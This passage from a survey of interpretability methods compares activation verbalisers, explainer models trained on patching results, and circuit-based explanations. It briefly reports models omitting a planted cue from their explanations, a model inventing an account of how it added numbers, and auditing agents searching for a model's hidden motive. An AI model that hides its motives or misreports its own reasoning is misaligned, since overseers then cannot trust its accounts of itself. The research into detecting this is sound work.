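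Questions about what the model would otherwise have done seem especially hard to answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether it had caused the error, and a judge tried to tell from the verbaliser's text whether it had. Scores did not improve after the first 100 training steps or with any of the changes to the method. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues (2026) in which several such methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would otherwise have done. The same information was missing when Eftekharizadeh's models left the planted cue out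 of their explanations, and an intervention supplies it directly.

### Training models on the results of experiments

Another approach is to train a model to predict the results of interpretability experiments. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this for three kinds of question about Llama-3.1-8B: which inputs activate a feature, how activation patching changes the output, and how removing part of the prompt changes the output. The training answers for all three come from existing methods.

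Llama-3.1-8B also explained its own features and activations better than two other models did. On features not seen in training, it scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with the reference descriptions, compared with 70 for Qwen3-8B and at most 74 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. The gap was wider for whole activations, where the simulation scores were 0.50 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.34 for the 70B model and 0.21 for Qwen.

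Li, Guo and colleagues call this privileged access, but Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative of the target, did about as well as the target on both tests (77 and 0.49). The advantage therefore seems to come from having internals similar to the target's, which is useful but less like introspection than the term suggests.

The patching task is the most relevant to circuits because its explanations are predictions that someone can check, such as that patching from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of" will make the model continue with "Italy". The experiments patch a quarter of the model's layers at a time, so they do not test claims about single heads. A trained explainer also learns any mistakes in its reference answers. If the standard descriptions of features are too broad, its own will be too.

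### Which failures circuit results remove

If a model says it added 36 and 59 by carrying, a checker with the attribution graph could mark that claim as unsupported, and a writer working from the graph would have no reason to mention carrying. Circuit results replace the model's guess about its own method with measurements, which the writer's knowledge can't alter. A language model writing the explanation may already know the capital of Texas, but that doesn't change the effect of patching a head. A verbaliser's knowledge, however, can enter its output, which is the only evidence the reader sees. A circuit-based claim such as "head 9.9 copies the name" also identifies where a researcher can intervene, unlike "the model is thinking about Mary".

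A language model given circuit results can still fill gaps in the data with plausible guesses, like the one Claude made about addition. Flaws in the circuit can also carry over into the explanation.

Patching needs a second prompt, so researchers must already suspect what to vary, whereas a verbaliser can be used without a hypothesis. When early versions of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, nobody knew which contrast to test. The verbaliser's texts repeatedly referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the reply began, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which translated prompts came with untranslated answers. Anthropic also tested whether auditing agents could find a model's hidden motive without access to its training data. Agents with the verbaliser succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. These rates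 are low for evidence, but high enough to make the verbaliser useful for generating hypotheses that researchers can then test with patching.
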